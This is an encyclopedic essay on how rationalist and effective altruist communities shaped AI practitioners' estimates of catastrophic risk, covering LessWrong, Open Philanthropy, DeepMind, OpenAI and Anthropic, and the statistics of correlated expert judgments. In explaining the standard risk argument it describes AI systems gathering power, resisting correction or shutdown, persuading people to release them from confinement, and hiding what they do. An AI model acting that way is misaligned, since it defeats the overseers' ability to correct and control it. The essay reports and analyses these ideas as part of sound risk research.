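# Rationalist and effective altruist influence on AI practitioners' estimates of catastrophic risk

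## The two communities, and how a group comes to share a risk estimate

Many people who research, build or test advanced AI systems think there is a real chance, often 10% or more, that the technology will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Such an estimate is nicknamed p(doom), for "probability of doom". Two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, played a large part in forming these estimates. Their members developed many of the arguments for expecting disaster and made a habit of stating the risk as a number, and quite a few of them went to work at AI companies.

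Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, traces the loudest warnings about AI to a single internet subculture, about twenty-five years old, whose alumni now staff the laboratories, the safety institutes and the foundations that pay for safety research. Duncan is a software engineer writing a polemic, and the social history of a warning doesn't settle whether it is true, but it does affect how much weight agreement deserves. If a hundred people give the same estimate because ninety-nine of them took it from the hundredth, a listener has learned roughly one person's opinion, far less than if each had worked it out alone. Most real groups fall somewhere between these cases. Judging where AI practitioners (people whose job is to research, build or test AI systems, including safety staff) fall requires knowing where the two communities came from and what they taught.

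### The rationalists

The rationalist community is a network of people who want to reason better and treat reasoning as a skill they can practise. It grew up around Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in 2006, and LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, spun off from it in 2009. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of posts that members call the Sequences. In them he describes the mistakes people make when they judge evidence and offers a remedy from probability theory, which is to start with a prior (the probability you assign before weighing a given piece of evidence) and move it as far as the evidence warrants. His fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* brought the same ideas to a much bigger audience. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users had found the site through it.

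Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, which he relaunched in 2021 as Astral Codex Ten, became a second gathering point for the community. The Center for Applied Rationality opened in Berkeley in 2012 to teach rationality techniques in workshops. The community is most active in person in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses.

AI was a concern of the rationalist community from the start. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, around 2000, years before he wrote the Sequences. The Center for Applied Rationality began as an offshoot of MIRI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values) to Yudkowsky's work, and reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit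 his writings, including his fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. Transformer is funded mostly by a foundation close to effective altruism. The rationalists also made it normal to put a probability on a belief about a one-off event, and so to ask a colleague, "what is your p(doom)?"

### The effective altruists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good. Its ideas come partly from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that people in rich countries owe far more to the distant poor than they give. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with the physician Bernadette Young, started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The Centre for Effective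 Altruism followed in 2012.

The American branch of effective altruism began in 2007, when former hedge fund employees Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. GiveWell then joined with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, to set up the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By June 2025 it had directed more than $4 billion in grants.

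Most early effective altruists cared about malaria nets and deworming, and AI gradually became a higher priority in the movement. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss analysed about 1,850 responses from people in the movement. They found that 35% called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty, which had led by a clear margin in 2015.

Two lines of reasoning led the movement there. One multiplies the probability of an outcome by its size. Müller and Spielkamp, who criticize this reasoning in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, explain that if an event that would affect almost unlimited future generations has even a 1% chance of happening, the product far exceeds any benefit that reaches only people alive today. Readers who accept this, and who also accept longtermism, the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions,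 will put preventing extinction ahead of nearly everything else. Müller and Spielkamp object that the 1% is a personal judgment about something with no precedent, so the product also rests on a guess.

The other argument is about neglect. Effective altruists look for important, tractable problems that get little attention, because an extra person or dollar achieves more there. In the mid-2010s hardly anyone worked on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he was surprised that such a potentially important issue had attracted so little attention, and that much of that attention came from effective altruists.

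Many people belong to both communities. In 2014, 39% of respondents to the effective altruists' own survey had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, though by 2024 that share had fallen to single digits. Rationalists care first about believing true things, while effective altruists care first about doing good, and some members of each group reject the other's label. A rationalist may expect AI to kill everyone and feel no duty to give away a tenth of their income, and an effective altruist may spend a career on farmed animals and hardly think about AI.

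In AI, the two communities have become harder to tell apart. Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* that the circles interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They followed its ideas through web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *The Soul of EA Is in Trouble*, an essay on effective altruism's own forum, describes a wave of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. A survey that measures the movement's influence by counting self-declared effective altruists will therefore miss people it shaped who have since dropped the name.

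### The argument they spread

Most versions of the case for expecting disaster follow the same steps. Companies want AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because such systems would be worth a great deal of money. Such a system works towards goals, in the sense that it chooses actions for their expected effects. Engineers train the system on examples and feedback rather than writing its goals by hand, and it may learn a different goal from the one they intended.

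The argument depends most on the step about power. Money, computing power and influence over people help with nearly any goal, while a system that has been switched off or retrained will usually fail to reach its original goal. So a capable system with almost any wrong goal would tend to gather power and resist correction. If it also planned better than people do, they might not be able to stop it. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, gave the standard illustration in 2003, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything within reach, including people, to make more of them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider readership.

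Critics attack the argument at different points. Müller and Spielkamp think it begins too late, because it assumes superintelligence will arrive and addresses only how to survive it. They see whether and how to build such systems as a political choice. Others doubt that AI systems will be the kind of agents the argument requires. If future systems lack stable goals, the step about power is much weaker. Transformer lists the assumption that AIs will be "rational agents" among the unsubstantiated claims that LessWrong has historically endorsed. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written on LessWrong that claims like this one lead some established academics to dismiss the people who post there.

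The argument doesn't include a probability, but a person can get one by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying. Suppose there are three steps: developers build such systems, some of these end up with harmful goals and seek power, and people fail to stop them. At 60% for each step, the product is about 22%. At 30%, it is under 3%. A twofold difference at each step becomes an eightfold difference in the result, and nobody can look up the right figure for any step. The people someone spends time with can therefore have a large influence on their estimate.

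### Four ways to arrive at the same number

If a group of AI practitioners all give high risk estimates, their agreement may come from selection, social influence, a shared framework of concepts, or common evidence.

Selection means that a group holds a view because people who already held it joined. Suppose a thousand engineers each estimate the risk alone, and most say 2% or 3% while a few dozen say 30%. Those few dozen are the ones likely to leave their jobs for AI safety. If they were surveyed a year later, every answer would be high, even though no one had changed their estimate. 80,000 Hours makes this sorting fairly efficient because it exists to steer people towards the problems it considers most pressing, and it currently ranks AI first.

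With social influence, members adopt the view from one another, and the conditions for this are present. Among effective altruists surveyed in 2024, 45% named personal contact with others in the movement as important to their getting involved. Transformer describes a field in which funders and researchers live and work in the same handful of buildings, and in which almost any safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. One form of influence is deference, which is moving one's estimate towards that of people one trusts without having checked their reasons. Deference can be sensible, because nobody can check everything and a newcomer does not reason better by ignoring a well-informed colleague. But an opinion reached by deference adds no evidence to the opinion it copies. Influence can also work through argument, when a colleague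 explains a consideration and the listener thinks it over and finds it sound, which is also how people learn.

A shared framework is harder to notice. Two people who have never met can reach the same number if they divide the problem the same way. Someone who has learned to picture AI as an agent with a goal will ask what happens if the goal is wrong, while someone who pictures it as an ordinary technology will ask who deploys it and under what rules, and may never consider takeover. Müller and Spielkamp describe a path to collapse that the usual framework overlooks, in which human rights violations erode democracy, eroded democracies fail to coordinate, and uncoordinated states cannot deal with threats to their survival. They consider this path about as plausible as collapse from misaligned AI and say that longtermists give it far less attention. There is a hint of the same effect in the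 EA survey. Pedersen and Moss found that respondents who agreed with longtermism, and with backing low-probability, high-impact projects, also tended to rate AI risk as a higher priority. Those who rated it highly tended to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts.

People who believe in the risk would say they agree because they share evidence. On this account, practitioners watch the same systems improve, read the same reports of failures, and draw the same conclusion because the facts support it. Even then, their opinions are not independent. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) studied how a decision maker's experts depend on one another when they share information. Two doctors' opinions based on one X-ray are worth less than two based on separate tests, and if a technician put the wrong patient's name on the film, both doctors are wrong.

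Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a model that helps to keep some of these apart. Each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the available cues plus some random noise:

x = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + e

The cues c are the evidence, the weights w are how much the expert relies on each piece, and e is noise. Two experts agree more when the cues are correlated, which corresponds roughly to common evidence, and when they weight the cues alike, which corresponds roughly to a shared framework. Correlation among the cues proved central, so judges who think quite differently can still agree closely if the available evidence is repetitive. Broomell and Budescu quote an earlier author who pointed out that open discussion also increases the overlap between experts. The model takes the experts as given, so it does not account for selection, such as who volunteered.

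In practice the routes overlap, as they did for Karnofsky. He first encountered the idea of AI risk in 2007 and was sceptical because so few people with relevant expertise worried about it. He guessed that the experts had good reasons which they weren't bothering to explain. He later gained evidence of a sort by getting to know AI researchers, seeing how they received Bostrom's book, and hearing reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico, and he concluded that no established field had really studied the question. Over the same years effective altruists came to influence him more, as he got to know more of them, raised his opinion of their judgment, and came to see them as the nearest thing his organisation had to a peer group. His framework also changed, and he became more willing to trust a simple argument with a strange conclusion. He wrote that these changes drove one another. In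 2025 he went to work on safety strategy at Anthropic. He was already worried when he joined, so a survey of staff opinion there would count him as one more worried insider because of selection.

Agreement alone cannot distinguish the four routes, because each of them predicts it. Patterns within the agreement also tend to fit several routes. For example, Pedersen and Moss found that the most engaged effective altruists gave AI risk a higher priority than the less engaged did, and that engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, gender or years in the movement. Worried people may engage more, engagement may make people worried through their friends or the concepts they pick up, or engaged people may have read more of the evidence. A survey on a single date cannot separate these explanations, because they differ in what happened before that date.

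### What 59 opinions are worth

Even without knowing the route, one can ask how much agreement is worth once people's mistakes overlap. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as some smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of judges is equally correlated, the smaller number is

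n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors, where an error is the gap between a person's estimate and the truth. If r is 0, one person's error doesn't help you predict anyone else's, and if r is 1, it lets you predict everyone else's exactly.

To derive the formula, suppose each person's error has variance σ². When the errors are independent, the average of m estimates has error variance σ²/m, which shrinks towards zero as m grows because errors in opposite directions cancel. When every pair of errors has correlation r, the average of n estimates has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives n_eff. As n grows, the variance of the correlated average falls only towards rσ², because the part of the error that everyone shares does not cancel.

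For example, 59 people answered a survey at a 2026 summit of AI safety leaders. If r = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 58 × 0.1 = 6.8, and their 59 answers are equivalent to about 8.7 independent judgments. If r = 0.3, the denominator is 18.4, and the answers are equivalent to about 3.2.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 59 people are worth | 118 people are worth | Ceiling for any number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
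| 0 | 59 | 118 | none |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Doubling the number of experts surveyed hardly helps if their errors are correlated. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) discussed the same result in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* and found it surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds very little new information. Adding someone who makes different mistakes does help. Broomell and Budescu cite earlier work by Robin Hogarth, who found that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation can help more than adding the most accurate individuals.

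Correlations between experts' judgments in other fields cannot simply stand in for r when choosing which row of the table applies to AI practitioners, because good judgments correlate with each other partly by correlating with the truth. In some fields these correlations are very strong. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average, and figures for sports, economics and medicine run from 0.76 to 0.97.

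Calculating r requires knowing the errors, which requires knowing the right answer. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) can apply an equal-correlation model to a long-running survey of professional economic forecasters because the figures they forecast come out later. Even when there is a track record, *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* notes that estimating correlations from a short history adds error of its own, which may be why simple averages so often do better than more sophisticated ones. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no track record from which to calculate r.

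The spread of the answers also doesn't reveal whether they share an error. Suppose 59 people give estimates between 20% and 60%. If a common cause made every estimate 15 points too high, the spread would be the same as without it, because all the estimates would shift equally. Even knowing the outcome would settle little, because the estimates are for a single event. If the world survives, the true risk could have been 1% or 40%.

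The formula is therefore a reason not to rely on head counts, but it cannot supply a corrected estimate. It does not show whether any shared error makes people too worried or too calm, and it applies equally to sceptics who took the same degrees and read the same textbooks. It also assumes that, apart from the overlap, errors average out to zero, which is not true when people are selected for their views. The few dozen engineers who said 30% and changed careers made their estimates independently, but their average would still misrepresent the thousand they came from.

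### Four tests

With r out of reach, what remains is to look for traces that the different routes would leave behind.

People who understand AI systems but never joined either community have seen much of the same public evidence as members. If their risk estimates are close to those of members, common evidence looks like a good explanation for the members' agreement. Much lower estimates would suggest selection, influence or framework. They could also mean that the outsiders haven't thought much about the question, so it matters how long they spent on it and what they had read.

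It is possible to detect whether members copy one another's estimates. People may say openly whose judgment they follow, or give one figure when asked for their own reasoning and another when asked for the view they would act on. If most members defer to the same few people, the group has roughly as many separate opinions as there are people being deferred to.

Researchers can test whether exposure to the arguments raises estimates by showing the arguments to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with those of people who saw nothing. A large rise would mean that the arguments themselves can raise estimates, even among people who did not choose to join either community. Little change would make it more likely that the communities' estimates come from selection, or from an influence slower than reading an essay. A rise would not show that the arguments are sound, since bad arguments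 persuade people too.

AI systems have changed enormously since Yudkowsky and Bostrom first wrote about them. If people base their risk estimates on evidence, those estimates should change when systems become more capable, or when researchers find that systems do or don't behave as the argument predicts. It would be a stronger sign if people who began far apart moved closer together as they saw the same results. But an unchanged estimate doesn't necessarily mean that someone ignored the evidence, because anyone who expected the last ten years to go roughly as they did had no reason to change their number.

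## DeepMind and OpenAI: how the ideas reached the first laboratories

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI met leading rationalists and effective altruists in person, and some of the same donors funded both the companies and the communities. Blog posts, grant pages and biographies document many of these contacts. It is harder to establish whether the contacts changed the founders' beliefs, and the founders wrote very little about how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

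### Yudkowsky's introduction

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Legg had the closest links to Yudkowsky's circle. He had completed his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 and won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI then called itself. Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders, presumably Legg.

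The company needed an investor, so Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel became an investor in the company.

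Yudkowsky made the introduction, but Thiel probably invested because he liked unpopular bets, and he doesn't seem to have been motivated by fear of AI. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of the same biography, he liked the deal in 2010 partly because it was so contrarian, and by late 2012 he had declined to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Mallaby, credits Luke Nosek of Thiel's firm Founders Fund with championing the investment when most people saw AI as a dead end.

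Jaan Tallinn is a clearer example of someone whose worry about AI led him to invest in it. He was a founding engineer at Skype and, as he told Edge, sold his shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. He later read Yudkowsky's essays, became a major donor to work on existential risk, and invested in DeepMind. He has said that his stakes in AI companies are a way to keep a voice in how they handle safety.

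### Legg's estimate in 2011

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user, began sending researchers a list of questions about AI risk. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* preserves his standard letter, in which he explained that he was not a journalist and was conducting an informal interview for a community blog. The site's own entry calls the series "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out", but the series produced one of the earliest numerical risk estimates from the founder of a major AI company.

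Kruel asked Legg for the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. He thought humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part. He wrote that he didn't know the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

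People sometimes cite this range as Legg's p(doom), but Kruel had asked for the probability of extinction *given badly done AI*. If Legg answered that question literally, his overall estimate also depends on how likely he thought developers were to build AI badly. For example, if he put that chance at one in five and thought well-made AI posed no danger, his overall range would be 1% to 10%. He may instead have ignored the condition, since he rephrased the question in his reply, but under either reading the top of his range was ten times the bottom.

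Some of Legg's other answers differed from what Yudkowsky was teaching at the time. Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI "provably friendly" before trying to build it. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term, and he thought they should. Legg called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because an abstract analysis would be shaky until people understood how such a system would work. A LessWrong reader objected that researchers can study a design and check that it is safe without building it. Legg also expected human developers to make a human-level system much more capable by scaling it up before it began to improve itself. But he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

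He was also uneasy about spreading the worry, warning that if mainstream researchers began to take the danger seriously, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and within two years a group that feared what Google might do with AGI had started a rival, OpenAI.

### What Musk and Altman took from the argument

Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind too. In June 2014, shortly before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, he told CNBC that he had wanted to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology. That August he recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He was already worried about AI, though the book may have made him more so. By several accounts, Hassabis had warned him about it in 2012. Yudkowsky's ideas may have influenced that warning through Legg, though no one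 has documented that link.

The safety conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought many of these people together. *The Scouts*, a podcast episode, places Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, at a 2015 gathering with Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, did not attend the Puerto Rico conference, but within two months he had published his own reasons for worrying about AI.

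In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that such a machine need not be evil to wipe people out, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using. This is the step about power in the standard argument. Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also wrote that, as a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often achieve their objective in ways nobody predicted.

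In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to monitor companies working on superhuman AI and to require safeguards, such as computers with no network connection. He doubted that isolation would stop anything except accidents, because humans would be the weak link. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's "AI-in-a-box thought experiments", in which one person plays an AI confined to a computer and tries, by typing alone, to persuade another person to let it out. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the sequel to the first week of March.

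Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser (who then ran MIRI) and "especially" Dario Amodei, a researcher who was friendly with Karnofsky and would later work at OpenAI. Others came from Y Combinator and the technology business. Effective altruists and rationalists therefore had a chance to influence the text, but the acknowledgement doesn't show which sentences they changed. Altman said he had planned to write only the post about regulation, but readers' reactions to the drafts convinced him that he needed to explain the danger first. He apparently believed in the threat before he asked them for comments.

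By June 2015 Sam Altman was planning a laboratory. In an email to Musk that later became public through a lawsuit, he proposed building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the safest version of the future. He added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". They announced OpenAI in December as a nonprofit that would spread AI's benefits as widely as possible.

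Prominent rationalists thought OpenAI's plan to share AI widely was a terrible idea. Within a week of its launch, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared the plan to sending every household instructions for an atomic device that destroys a hemisphere if anyone builds it slightly wrong. If a single mistake can be fatal, giving more people the technology creates more chances to make one. Yudkowsky later said on a podcast that he had cried alone at night over OpenAI's creation. OpenAI's founders shared his belief that AGI could destroy humanity but reached the opposite conclusion about what to do.

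In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a press feature reposted on a blog, suggests that Altman may have been trolling Yudkowsky, who wanted the work to stop. Other accounts support Altman's claim about DeepMind. The evidence for his claim about OpenAI is mostly his own statement, made eight years after the event, and neither of his 2015 posts mentions Yudkowsky by name.

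### Open Philanthropy's grant and the board seat

The effective altruists' first large investment in OpenAI came in March 2017. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years, with a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance jointly with one other director. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, reports the same sum and terms. Seven months later, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, of $3.75 million over three years, according to its page on that award. This was an eighth of the sum it had recommended for OpenAI.

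Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the funder replied with this larger proposal. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, encourage alignment research, and push for serious study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups such as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It said publicly that it was trying to influence OpenAI's priorities.

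The funder described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" but acknowledged that it had earlier doubted OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, because it might be important to keep some breakthroughs secure. The funder believed OpenAI had since moved towards this view but did not claim credit for the change.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. On the same page, it said it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates for such a partnership "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It did not say which advisers it had consulted. But a reader who treated the funder's confidence in OpenAI and the researchers' own confidence as separate opinions could easily have been counting one opinion twice.

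Critics within effective altruism have since asked whether the money did harm by helping OpenAI grow. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a post on the movement's forum, quotes Karnofsky's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karnofsky said the board seat was meant to help with governance at a crucial early time, and that some people believe OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance.

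### The board dispute of November 2023

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic. That September, OpenAI appointed Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to the board, and co-founder Greg Brockman praised her thinking about AI's long-term risks (OpenAI, 2021). Toner had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Another director, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had sat on the board of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

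On 17 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

Toner and McCauley were two of six directors and could not have removed Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo, who had no comparable ties to effective altruism. Much of the commentary therefore oversimplified the dismissal by treating it as effective altruists trying to stop a dangerous technology. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about safety procedures. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, concluded that it arose from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about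 product safety or the pace of development. Neither account is disinterested, since Toner had reason to defend her vote and OpenAI hired the firm. None of the four directors who voted to remove Altman justified the decision with an estimate of catastrophic risk.

The revolt doesn't show what the staff thought about risk either. An employee could believe that AI might kill everyone and still want Altman back out of loyalty, to protect the value of their shares, or because OpenAI's researchers would go to Microsoft if the company collapsed.

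### Paul Christiano

Christiano carried ideas from the communities into OpenAI more directly than any director did. He wrote about alignment on LessWrong and in effective altruist circles before joining the company. In 2016 he and Amodei co-wrote, with others, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, calls influential. The paper described safety as a set of problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on, such as how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that it was never told to avoid.

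From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the method described in a 2017 paper he wrote with Legg, Amodei and others, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways the model predicts the person will prefer. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which they could recognise but not easily specify in code. OpenAI later used the same method to turn its language models into ChatGPT. Christiano had pursued the idea because of long-term risk, but it became standard practice, and engineers could use it without accepting any estimate of that risk.

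He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked for the US government's AI safety institute and its successor. On 9 September 2026 he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had also joined the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation says he attends that board only as a non-voting observer. OpenAI set up the committee in 2024 with Altman among its leaders (OpenAI, 2024). Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024) reported that Altman left it that September.

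In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 11.5% over the second and third years, or nearly 6% a year, if nothing goes wrong in the first. He expected the danger to grow as companies automate AI research and each generation of systems helps build the next. He also pointed out that developers train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He cited recent incidents as evidence that this is more than theoretical.

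He called the figures his "all-things-considered" risk. In these communities, the phrase means an estimate that also gives weight to what other people believe, whereas an independent impression rests only on one's own reasoning. He did not say how far other people's views had moved his. He also warned that the numbers expressed a subjective belief and did not come from a precise or stable model.

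Christiano is also evidence that members of these communities do not all arrive at the same estimate. A reader who commented on his statement, and who had followed the field since about 2010, remembered him and Yudkowsky as its two main intellectual leaders. The two used many of the same concepts but disagreed about the odds for years. Yudkowsky thought alignment was so difficult that it needed new theoretical foundations, while Christiano thought people had a reasonable chance of aligning systems built with existing methods.

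Some members of Christiano's community objected to his appointment. One resigned from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre where Christiano's outlook has been influential, and argued that AI companies had captured the safety movement. Others asked about the agreement not to criticise OpenAI that Christiano signed when he left in 2021, and he acknowledged that he had never discussed it publicly. One reader asked whether the committee could delay a release, and added that a delay would not prevent extinction anyway, because most of the risk comes from training models and running them internally. Another quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which allows the committee to halt a release.

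### What the founders would probably have believed anyway

The basic worry is older than either community. In 1951 Alan Turing said that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He said people would benefit only if the machine was docile enough to stay under control. Anyone who read widely about AI could have found these ideas without LessWrong.

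Legg would probably have worried about the danger of AI even without Yudkowsky's circle. He has said that he began expecting human-level AI by about 2028 around 2001, after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and in December 2011 he wrote that he was leaving that estimate unchanged "once again". His doctoral work concerned AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that chooses whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward. Someone who studies such an agent has good reason to wonder what it would do to people who got in its way. But Legg already knew Yudkowsky's circle by the time he estimated the probability of extinction, so his estimate isn't evidence of what he would have said without their influence.

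Hassabis's ambition had other sources. UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine* starts his story in 1994, when, as a Cambridge student, he read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and formal systems, and concluded that logic alone could not produce intelligence. Mallaby (2026) recounts in *The Infinity Machine* that Hassabis later recognised himself in *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy on whom humanity's survival depends. These books help explain why he wanted to build AGI, but not how dangerous he thought it was.

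Altman's 2015 posts draw on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and he speculated that alien civilisations may be invisible because machines replaced them. Robert Wright observes in his NonZero Newsletter that Silicon Valley has a disproportionate number of science fiction fans. Yudkowsky came from much the same culture, so he and Altman could have developed similar fears partly because they had read similar books. Without Bostrom and the people who commented on his drafts, Altman would probably still have feared superhuman AI, but he might not have explained the danger in terms of goals and resources, or known whom to ask for comments.

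Christiano's career is much harder to imagine without the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He would presumably have become a researcher of some kind, but in the early 2010s there was hardly any alignment research outside them. The communities affected OpenAI at least as much through the people and money they supplied as through anything its founders read.

Numerical estimates of catastrophic risk are rare in these early years. Legg gave his range because a LessWrong user asked for one. Altman called AI the greatest threat to humanity but gave no probability in either post. Open Philanthropy justified its $30 million by saying it would pay a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact", but didn't estimate the chance of catastrophe.

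One later exchange bears on whether direct argument changed a founder's estimate. In 2023 Altman sent a draft of an OpenAI statement about AGI to Soares, who published his reply as *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*. Soares thought that Altman had cut and reworded passages to leave room for more points of view, sometimes including MIRI's, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change Altman's own probabilities. This is only the impression of Soares, who had hoped to persuade Altman. Altman did not publish a probability from before or after the exchange.

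## Anthropic and the career path from effective altruism into AI companies

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 to build advanced AI while studying how to make it safe. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and people who say that AI developers are afraid of AI often have its employees in mind. The company has unusually close ties to effective altruism, so its employees' worry could have come from the movement, from their work, or from both.

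### The first investors

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who had earlier invested in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021. According to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the round raised $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind Open Philanthropy, also invested. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then effective altruism's most famous donor, provided $500 million of a $580 million round. Two of his senior staff also invested smaller amounts in that round.

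Bankman-Fried's shares carried no votes, so they gave him little say in how Anthropic was run. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Fortune (2025) reported that FTX's stake in Anthropic sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying the exchange's customers.

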